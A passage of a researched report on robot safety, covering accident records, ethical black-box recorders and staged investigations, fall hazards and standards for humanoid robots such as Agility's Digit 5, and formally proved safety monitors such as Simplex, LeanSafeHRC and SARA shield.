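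Injuries are more common, but the records give just as little detail. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, each with a description of one to three sentences. In 55 percent of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33 percent they could not tell whether it had power. Descriptions that leave out such basic facts are unlikely to show what the software was doing.

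Individual investigations by NIOSH and its state partners provide more detail. These are voluntary and anonymous, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues. One of them concerned a 45-year-old man who died in December 2015 at a water-bottling plant in Washington State, where driverless forklifts moved the pallets. A forklift stopped and sounded an alarm if its sensors detected an obstacle. Once someone removed the obstacle, the forklift restarted by itself, unless that person had first pressed the emergency stop. Strips of torn plastic wrap often set off the sensors.

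The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the likely sequence of events. The man heard an alarm and reached under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic, without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably kneeling outside the area the sensors covered. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

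The protective stop had worked, and the forklift restarted as designed. The manual told workers to press the emergency stop first, and the investigators recommended better training and written procedures. They did not suggest changing the restart, although requiring someone to press a button before the forklift moved again would also have protected a worker who forgot the rule.

The investigators' account is preliminary and cites no data from the forklift. A colleague found the man already slumped over the machine, so they had to infer what had happened. A log of the sensor's readings and the forks' movements could have shown whether the obstacle disappeared just before the forks came down.

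### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* summarises the proposal as a legal requirement for every robot to keep a time-stamped log of its internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data. The EU's new Machinery Regulation will make some logging compulsory.

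*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a data recorder in robots that interact directly with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record carries a date, a time and a checksum.

The draft has fields for each motor's intended and actual positions, for touch sensors, camera images and sound, and for a "robot decision code and reason". But it requires only two operational fields, the robot's clock time and the checksum. The others are optional, probably because robots differ so much in their equipment. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still leave out the information an investigator would most want.

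### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) set out the plan. Some volunteers would play the victim and the witnesses, and others would investigate without knowing what had happened.

In the first scenario, an elderly person lived alone with a care robot. A neighbour found the resident injured on the floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. During the pandemic, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues rehearsed the scenario online by interviewing people who played witnesses (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021). The team then ran a pilot in a Bristol laboratory in April 2022. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) wrote that the two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident by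 combining its log with witness testimony that was "not always reliable". According to RoboTIPS, a different pair of investigators succeeded in July.

In June 2023 the team staged an investigation into a robot dog whose behaviour had distressed a young girl. The investigators determined from interviews and the log that a software virus had changed how the toy behaved.

The most detailed account is *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), which describes an accident that volunteers acted out in February 2024. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul was wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame for lifting heavy loads, when he got into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went on lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, until a box fell on his face and knocked him out.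 He said afterwards that the exoskeleton had stopped responding.

The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings of the arm muscles' electrical activity and the commands that the exoskeleton derived from those readings. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault kept the muscle data from reaching the recorder.

The two investigators established with high confidence why Paul was hurt. Every value in the log fell to zero at the time of his accident, which they took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. It had, because the organisers had disconnected it. But the investigators later realised that a failed recorder could also have produced the zeros. They recommended a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot has power and is working.

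They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but they could not be sure without the muscle data. The readings were also a second apart, so the log could have missed a quick shove. The data recorder in the Toyota Corolla had the same limitation.

The investigators also found the log hard to read. They had no exoskeleton expert on the team and asked for software that would plot the values or play them back. They had interviewed the witnesses before looking at the log, and afterwards thought they would have asked better questions if they had looked at it first. But they also saw a risk in starting with the log, because it can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

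These exercises are good evidence that a simple recorder can help people who were not present, though the test was small, with two investigators working for a day. They are weaker evidence about robots that learn, because nobody had to explain a decision that came from training. The care robot followed a preset behaviour, a virus altered the toy dog, and someone cut the exoskeleton's power.

### Why a complete log may not explain a learned decision

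*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that a recorder could let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The argument concerned robots with a separate component for ethical reasoning, and the recorder would store that component's successive states. This is a reasonable expectation for software that follows written rules. The Tempe log shows that the software relabelled Herzberg as a "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact and then predicted that she would stand still. The rule about tracking history, which anyone can read, explains why the new label led to that prediction.

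No such rule explains why the label was "bicycle". A neural network turns sensor readings into a label through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers learned in training. A full log could record the lidar and camera data, the label and every number in between, which would show exactly what the network did. But none of those numbers has to correspond to a reason that a person would recognise, such as "it has wheels". Reading the source code, as Toyota's critics did, would not help much either, because the code only specifies how to do the arithmetic.

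A log can still be more informative if it records the network's scores as well as its labels. Networks of this kind usually compute a score for each possible label and report the label with the highest score. If "vehicle" scored 0.41 and "other" 0.39, a tiny change in the sensor data could reverse their order, but an investigator who saw only the label wouldn't know the scores had been so close.

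Investigators can learn more by replaying the recorded sensor data through a saved copy of the same software. They first check that it produces the same labels, then change one thing at a time. In the Tempe case, they could delete the bicycle from the data, move Herzberg half a metre or brighten the scene. If the label settled on "pedestrian" as soon as the bicycle was gone, that would be strong evidence that the bicycle had caused the confusion. However, these tests can mislead, because a network may produce odd labels when the edited data doesn't resemble any real scene.

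Even a clear result would show only what the label depended on. To find out why, investigators would need the training data, which a recorder in the car does not contain. With that data they could, for example, count how many of the examples showed people pushing bicycles.

Replay also requires much more data than a basic recorder stores. Investigators need the raw sensor readings, their exact timing and the version of the software that was running. The twelve values a second recorded in the exoskeleton would not be enough to rerun a network that interprets camera images.

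Companies can use the same method to test a repair. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune. But once the new software brakes, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have detected. A simulation has to supply what happens next, including how the pedestrian would have moved. Volvo, for instance, assumed that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

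The accident a repair was written for is an easy test of that repair, because the developers knew what would happen. Cruise's search for comparable situations was a harder test, but Cruise chose the situations and ran the tests itself. For an independent check, the company would have to hand over the recorded data and both versions of the software, and let someone else choose the cases.

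## Humanoid robots: when stopping safely also depends on software

Cutting the power makes a robot arm, a radiotherapy machine or a driverless forklift much less dangerous, but a humanoid robot, which is shaped roughly like a person and usually stands on two legs, falls over when it loses power. Engineers call the condition in which a machine can no longer hurt anyone its "safe state". For an arm, this normally means standing still without power. A two-legged robot must first reach a position it can hold without power, and it needs working sensors, software and motors to get there.

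### Stopping an arm and stopping a biped

A typical arm stops in four steps:

1. A scanner detects a person, or someone presses a button, and a signal reaches the safety controller.
2. The safety controller cuts the power to the motors at once (a category 0 stop), or lets them slow the arm first (a category 1 stop).
3. Springs close the brakes in the joints as soon as the current that holds them open disappears.
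4. The arm stays where it is, even if every computer in it has crashed.

Most breakdowns in a robot arm make the designer's job easier, because a blown fuse or a broken wire usually stops the arm too. The stopped arm may still drop its load or keep someone pinned, but it needs no software to stay still.

A biped in mid-stride has more to do:

1. Its sensors detect something, and software classifies it as a person.
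2. The safety controller orders a stop but leaves the motors powered.
3. The walking software estimates the robot's tilt, speed and load.
4. It chooses a spot for the next foot and moves the leg there, sometimes for several steps.
5. The robot lowers itself until it is kneeling or sitting.
6. The safety controller confirms the position and cuts the power.

A simple model shows how much the fourth step depends on good data. It treats the robot as a single weight at a constant height *h*, moving forward at speed *v* on a leg that weighs nothing. The robot comes to rest if its foot lands this far ahead of the weight, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

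distance = *v* × √(*h*/*g*)

To stop, a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 metre per second must step 0.30 metres ahead of that centre. If the software underestimates the speed by 20 percent, the foot lands 6 centimetres short and the robot tips past it. The length of the foot gives some margin, and another step can correct the error if there is clear floor to step on.

The designer also has to decide what happens if the stop takes too long. An arm's safety controller can cut the power after a fixed delay, whatever the main computer is doing. A biped that loses power before it has finished kneeling will fall, but if its safety controller waits, faulty walking software may keep the robot moving near the person.

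Agility Robotics, an American company, ran into this problem with its humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an early version had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell whenever it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility then put a safety PLC, a small industrial computer for safety functions, inside the robot. It also added a category 1 stop, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes as keeping the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, the grade that most industrial robots need.

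Agility says the PLC could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. That works if the PLC can lower the robot safely by itself, or if the bug has not affected the software that lowers it. Otherwise the PLC can only cut the power and let the robot fall. Agility did not consider these measures sufficient and kept every Digit at a customer's site behind physical barriers.

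### How much energy a fall releases

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times *g* times the drop in its centre of mass, the point where its weight balances. For a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres:

60 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 412 joules

The latest Digit is more than twice as heavy, at 129 kilograms, and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to Фокин (2026) in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1. The table compares the two with an arm like the one that packed small parts, assuming that 15 kilograms of the arm are moving. The drops are also assumptions, because they depend on a robot's shape and posture.

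| Machine | Assumed motion | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Packing arm | 15 kg at 1 m/s | 7.5 |
| 60 kg humanoid, standing | drops 0.7 m | 412 |
| Digit 5, standing | drops 0.7 m | 886 |
| Digit 5, kneeling | drops 0.3 m | 380 |

A person under the robot would absorb only part of this energy, because the floor and the robot's joints would take the rest, but even a small fraction could exceed the energy of the arm's collision. The force and pressure limits for collaborative arms therefore offer little help with falls. An integrator can meet those limits by slowing an arm down, but a falling robot accelerates whatever its settings are.

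A fall also affects how far away people need to be. A rigid pole as tall as Digit 5 that starts out leaning 5 degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor. Someone walking towards it at the standard 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.1 metres in that time, so the pole could hit a person who was up to 3.9 metres away when it started to fall. The packing arm needed a distance of 1.19 metres, including allowances. A real humanoid would probably crumple at the knees and land closer, although outstretched arms or a load would extend its reach.

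### What the standards leave out

No existing standard fully covers a biped in a factory. According to the proposal for a new standard, which BSI published, none of those in force dealt with robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration but not the risks of a robot that moves around. Its 2025 edition also does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025). A separate ISO draft for other mobile robots in industry excludes balancing robots.

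| Standard | What it covers | Why it does not fit a factory biped |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | industrial robots and their integration | leaves out the risks of mobility |
| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks | excludes balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 | service robots | does not address industrial workplaces |
| Draft for industrial mobile robots | other mobile robots in industry | excludes balancing robots |

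The draft of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard would apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also would not cover robots that a person steers continuously, or hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid.

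The comment period on the working draft closed in June 2025, according to ISO's record of the project. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft and was under expert review (ISO stage 30.20). National standards bodies still had to vote on a later version before publication. In October, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that robots would leave their cages within 18 months and that the rules were nowhere near ready.

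Part 1 covers only the robot, although the safety of robot arms has already been shown to depend heavily on the load, the layout and the settings. A second part, on integrating the robot into a workplace, is planned. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a European version of Part 1, begun in January 2026. It will make conformity assessment easier only if the EU cites it as a harmonised standard.

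In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a much larger set of rules, with at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028 on subjects from test methods to ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Deployment is moving faster than the standards. In June the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies started a programme that aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

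The companies that build the robots are helping to write the rules. Agility proposed the ISO standard, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplies Digit's safety computer, contributes to it. This is normal, and few outsiders know as much about how these robots fail. Agility argues that a consensus standard draws on more experience than one company's practices. But a company with a robot nearly ready for sale also has a reason to prefer requirements that the robot already meets.

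### A robot that kneels when someone approaches

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on September 15, 2026, as the first Digit designed to work near people without barriers. It can carry up to 50 pounds, and Agility plans to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, gives the commercial reason for removing barriers, saying that a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20.

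When Digit 5 detects a person nearby, it can walk around them, stop or sit down. It also gives light and sound signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. The company's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the system detects.

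Kneeling makes sense for a robot that cannot simply switch off. In the table's example, it cuts the energy of a possible fall by more than half, and a stable kneeling robot should not fall if it loses power. The risk is greatest while the robot is lowering itself, because it still depends on its motors and software and the person may still be walking towards it. It therefore has to detect people early enough to finish kneeling before they are within its reach.

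Cameras and other vision sensors supply the data for this, and Agility's AI algorithms interpret it on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer built for industrial robots. A separate group of processors on Thor, the Functional Safety Island, monitors the rest of the chip. The island has its own power supply line and clocks, according to NVIDIA, so a fault elsewhere on the chip is less likely to disable it.

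NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable". IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and SIL 3 roughly matches performance level e. "Capable" means a designer may use the part in a function of that grade if everything else in the function also qualifies. In Digit, the rest of the function includes the cameras, the network that recognises people and the software that makes the robot kneel. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* tells users to check the certification documents for the exact configuration and scope.

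NVIDIA (2026) and Agility announced in June that NVIDIA's inspection laboratory would examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification". The laboratory checks whether a customer has integrated NVIDIA's products correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland, for the final decision. A US accreditation board has approved the laboratory, and the head of the board's parent organisation said this confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. Because NVIDIA sells the computer it is inspecting, the outside agency's work still matters most.

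NVIDIA's June press release describes that outside work more cautiously than its technical post does. The post states that assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland "confirm compliance across both domains", meaning cars and robots. The press release says that TÜV SÜD had inspected the chip and the basic software under the car industry's standard, while TÜV Rheinland was still examining whether the robot platform was ready for certification. Neither assessment covers a complete Digit robot.

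When Agility announced Digit 5, the claim that the robot is safe around people was the company's own. Before the robot existed as a product, Agility's chief executive had made a stronger claim in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*: "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." Agility may have good test results, but a buyer would need to know how often the system misses a person, in what conditions, and how often the robot fails to kneel.

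Agility Robotics has also added protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the company has partnered with FORT Robotics, which supplies a stop button that a supervisor can carry and systems that give the robot information beyond what its own sensors detect. The button helps only if the supervisor notices the danger in time, and the robot must still stop without falling.

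### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, another American maker, concerns how a company treats safety before any outsider assesses its product. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, and had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

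*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports a former Figure engineer's allegations that he warned executives the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull" and that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims. According to The Rundown Robotics, the company says it dismissed him for poor performance and has promised to fight the case.

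These were the two sides' opening positions, and no court had tested them when the reports appeared. An engineer could check the allegation about force fairly easily by measuring the force of a robot's impacts with the instruments that integrators already use on collaborative arms. The dispute over why Gruendel lost his job depends on emails and witnesses, and its outcome would not settle whether the robots are safe.

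### Whether AI belongs in the safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a learned system should protect people. Michael Bearman argues in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) that AI can make a warehouse more productive, but that a system independent of the AI steering the robot should be responsible for safety.

Robots conventionally detect people with a laser scanner, which stops the robot for any object in its protective zone without having to recognise it. An engineer can test the scanner with a few standard objects and calculate how often its parts will fail. A neural network that recognises people can miss someone who is half-hidden, wearing a costume or in an unusual posture, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

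NVIDIA, by contrast, argues in a technical post that traditional safety, designed for structured spaces, no longer works as robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". The practical complaint is that a scanner cannot tell a person from a pillar. A robot that knelt for every pillar, pallet and parked cart would get little work done.

In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loading a trailer crawls or stops because its onboard sensors register the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles. NVIDIA's design uses cameras in the building to monitor the loading area and a learned system to detect people. If no one is there and the forklift is inside the trailer, a simple program on the isolated processors switches off the forklift's onboard protection. When someone enters the area, the program switches the protection back on. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

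The design includes a monitor that checks for conditions in which the learned system may be unreliable, such as a blocked camera, dim lighting or images unlike those it was trained on. If it finds one, the forklift's own protection comes back on. This is a sensible precaution, but it is weaker when the network misses a person in a clear, ordinary image, because nothing about the image would trigger the monitor and the isolated processors would carry out the wrong instruction without error.

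The effect of a system's errors therefore matters more than whether it contains AI. If a learned system can only add stops to those a scanner already triggers, its mistakes waste time, but if it can also cancel the scanner's stops, failing to detect one person can remove the protection. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice and delayed braking by one second because they feared false alarms.

Humanoids also make Bearman's separation harder. A separate safety layer can stop an arm by cutting its power, but a standing biped would fall, so the layer has to rely on software that can balance. If that software came from AI training, the safety function still includes AI even when a plain scanner detects the person. A maker could give the robot a separate, simpler program for kneeling, or a wider base so that it stands without power. Engineers can also put a small monitor that has been proved correct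 around a complex controller, but on a balancing robot the monitor still needs a safe action to switch to.

Agility accepts that learned detection needs more evidence than ordinary software. It proposes measuring the models' performance, including how well the system detects their failures, and then monitoring robots in use for conditions that developers did not foresee. The rules for this are still immature. NVIDIA lists ISO/IEC TR 5469 among the "rigorous standards" for Digit, but it is a technical report, which gives guidance and sets no requirements. A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation.

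*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

### What the first deployments can show

By September 2026, Digit robots had worked more than 65,000 hours, and Agility was operating at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal. If no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the record would show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happened less than about once in 22,000 hours. Demonstrating level d this way would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The record also comes from earlier models that worked behind barriers and did not rely on detecting people, so it is useful evidence about wear, falls and breakdowns, but not about how reliably Digit 5 detects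 people. Legged humanoids are also less predictable near people, and riskier, than similar robots on wheels, according to Claims Journal.

Demonstrations are even weaker evidence because, as Koetsier points out in his article on safety cages, a polished one leaves out the rare, confusing situations that determine whether a robot is safe. In the same article, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that robots need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure. According to the article, humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the infrastructure for this kind of learning. Cass's company has an interest in the subject, but the Tempe and San Francisco accidents show how much rare events matter.

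A trial on a real production line can show more than a demonstration can, but mainly about productivity. If a humanoid picked and packed parts with 96 percent success, managers would know how much work to expect from it but little about the risk of injury. A failed pick may only mean a dropped part, and a robot can hit someone with its elbow while packing a part correctly.

Injuries would have to be far rarer than failed picks. Suppose a robot makes one pick a minute and injures someone once in 100,000 picks. It would injure someone about every 1,700 hours, or roughly once a year if it worked one shift a day, but a trial of 1,000 picks would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no injury. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 picks without an injury, with people close enough to be hurt during every pick.

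## A proved safety monitor around an unproved controller

A trial of 300,000 picks would be evidence only about the software that ran during it, and developers may change a robot's controller before the trial ends. Some engineers therefore stop trying to show that the complex controller is safe. They put a safety monitor, a much smaller program, between the controller and the motors. The monitor checks each action the controller proposes and overrides any that could make a safe stop impossible. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program this small is correct, meaning that it works in every situation their model allows, not only in those somebody tested.

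### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the robot's normal work. It may be complex, may adapt as it runs, and does not have to guarantee anything.
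- The high-assurance controller is a backup that keeps the machine safe, even if the work suffers.
- The decision module chooses between them. It hands control to the backup when a proposed action might lead to danger, and hands it back once the machine is safe and stable.

In the original design, engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance. The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll and pull-up. The Therac-20's protective circuits did a similar job by blocking the beam regardless of what the program had commanded.

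Certifying the backup in advance rules out many good controllers, because they are too complex to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement by checking the backup's commands while the system runs. They proved that the arrangement is safe and tried it on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

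### Why one check per cycle is enough

A robot moving at full speed 20 centimetres from a person has not hurt anyone yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the robot can still stop in time, as well as whether it is touching someone now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup controller can keep the machine within its safety limits indefinitely from that state.

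The argument for the whole design is a proof by induction:

1. At the start, the robot can stop safely, usually because it is standing still.
2. In each control cycle, the monitor accepts a proposed action only if the robot could still stop safely after carrying it out.
3. If the monitor rejects the action, the robot carries out the safe stop that it already had available.
4. The robot can therefore stop safely after the first cycle, after the second, and after every later one.

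These steps don't depend on how the controller chose its action, so a manufacturer can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof, as long as the monitor, brakes and sensors stay the same.

The monitor makes the machine slower because it must reject every action that it cannot show to be safe, including many that would have been harmless. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by the most the machine's state could change in one cycle, and have the monitor switch to the backup when the state is outside this smaller set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks take little computing time but become overcautious when the calculation behind them recognises too few states as recoverable.

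### A braking rule for robots among moving people

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, carried out this kind of proof for wheeled robots. Their model combines the software's decisions with the equations of motion. In each cycle the robot may brake, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or pick a new curve and accelerate. It may accelerate only if its distance *d* from every obstacle satisfies this condition:

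d > v²/(2b) + V × v/b + (A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × (v + V))

- *v* is the robot's present speed.
- *b* is the braking rate it can rely on.
- *A* is its maximum acceleration.
- *ε* is the longest time between two decisions.
- *V* is the highest speed at which an obstacle, such as a person, can move.

The formula is easier to check in the worst case on a straight line, where the robot accelerates for one whole cycle and then brakes, while the person walks straight towards it until it stops. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second when the cycle starts, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the robot accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The robot reaches 1.1 metres per second by the end of the cycle and takes another 0.55 seconds to stop.

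| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Robot accelerating | 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² | 0.105 |
| Robot braking | 1.1² ÷ (2 × 2) | 0.3025 |
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.55) | 1.04 |
| Total | | 1.4475 |

With the same values, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.3975, which is also 1.4475 metres. Its components resemble those of the ISO separation distance, with an allowance for the robot speeding up before its next decision.

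The example also shows how the induction works. If the robot brakes immediately, the distance it needs is the sum of only the first two terms of the formula, which is 1.05 metres at its present speed. If it starts just over 1.4475 metres away and accelerates for a cycle, the gap shrinks to just over 1.1825 metres. Its speed is then 1.1 metres per second, and the first two terms add up to exactly 1.1825 metres. The robot can still stop in time but has used up its margin, so the monitor must now make it brake.

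The proof also covers curved paths. To simplify the algebra, Mitsch and colleagues measured distance along each of the floor plan's two axes and used the larger distance. A person standing diagonally from the robot may therefore have to be up to 2.05 metres away before the robot is allowed to accelerate. They later proved a less cautious version of the rule that uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses. Under that version, a robot holding its speed needs 1.31 metres instead of 1.45.

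### What "safe" means in the theorem

Mitsch and colleagues proved a property that they call passive safety. In symbols it reads:

v ≠ 0 → distance > 0

The safety property requires that whenever the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. A gap of one millimetre is enough. The property also allows a person to walk into the robot after it has stopped, and it allows the robot to stop anywhere, including in a doorway or in front of an oncoming vehicle.

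The theorem also requires that the robot start at a standstill, that its brakes always achieve the rate *b*, that its software decide at least once every *ε* seconds, and that no obstacle move faster than *V*. The model treats robots and obstacles as points, so an engineer who applies it must enlarge each obstacle by the shape of the robot.

A stricter property, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave a moving obstacle enough room to stop, so the robot must add the obstacle's reaction and braking distance to the required distance. If a driver approaches on a cart at 1.6 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, this adds 1.44 metres and roughly doubles the required distance, to 2.89 metres.

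### LeanSafeHRC: proving the program but not the motion

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) approaches the problem from the software side, using Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The same code can therefore run as the monitor and be proved correct. The usual approach is to prove a model correct and then write a separate program, which may not match the model.

The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with four stored thresholds: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. It then computes one of four risk levels. The distance sets a starting level, and other problems can raise it but never lower it.

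| Risk level | Typical trigger | Actions the policy permits | Action the monitor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | nobody near and no limit exceeded | all four | continue |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or speed too high | reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | reduce speed |
| Danger | person within the stop distance, or force too high | protective stop, emergency stop | protective stop |
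| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop | emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems about the monitor: it never chooses an action the policy forbids, it lets the robot continue unhindered only when the risk level is "safe", and it always chooses the mildest action the policy permits. Rashid then ran the monitor on seven invented situations from an assembly task and got the expected result each time. In one, a person was at a safe distance but the contact force was too high, and the monitor ordered a protective stop.

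All three theorems follow almost directly once the program assigns one action to each risk level, as the last column of the table does, and Rashid does not claim that the individual proofs are difficult. The theorems still rule out real mistakes, such as a later edit that lets the robot continue at the "warning" level.

The theorems do not show that the robot will stop before it reaches someone, because LeanSafeHRC contains no model of motion. They hold for any thresholds, including a stop distance of zero, at which closeness would not trigger a stop until contact. A stop distance of half a metre would be far too short for the robot in the worked example, but the same proofs would still hold. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever sets up the robot. The proofs also do not cover the sensors, and nobody has yet connected the monitor to a real robot or to live sensor data.

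Mitsch and colleagues proved that a rule keeps a moving robot from hitting anything, and Rashid proved that a program follows a rule, but neither did both. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that came close to doing so. It used a proof assistant to verify a C program for the same kind of obstacle avoidance, but argued the physical part only on paper.

### Shields that calculate where a person could be

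Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has taken the monitor idea to real robot arms. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, present SARA shield, which works as follows in every control cycle:

1. It takes the next short step of the planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
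2. It calculates all the space that each part of the arm could occupy during this time.
3. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body could reach, assuming speeds of up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the step.
5. If they overlap, the arm takes the step only if it would be moving gently enough at the moment of contact.
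6. Otherwise the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

Engineers call the calculation in the second and third steps reachability analysis. The rest is the same induction as before, except that SARA shield can permit contact. The energy it permits depends on whether the arm could trap the person against something. For contact between a hand and a sharp-edged tool, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move away. Distinguishing these cases allows the arm to move faster most of the time.

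To measure the loss of speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under different safety methods, compared with an arm that had no protection.

| Method | Share of the path completed with a blunt tool | Proved safe under the paper's assumptions |
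|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

The simple stopping zone did so badly partly because the tasks kept people close to the arm. In a test with a real arm, where the user could react to its movements, SARA shield reached 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for stopping at the last moment.

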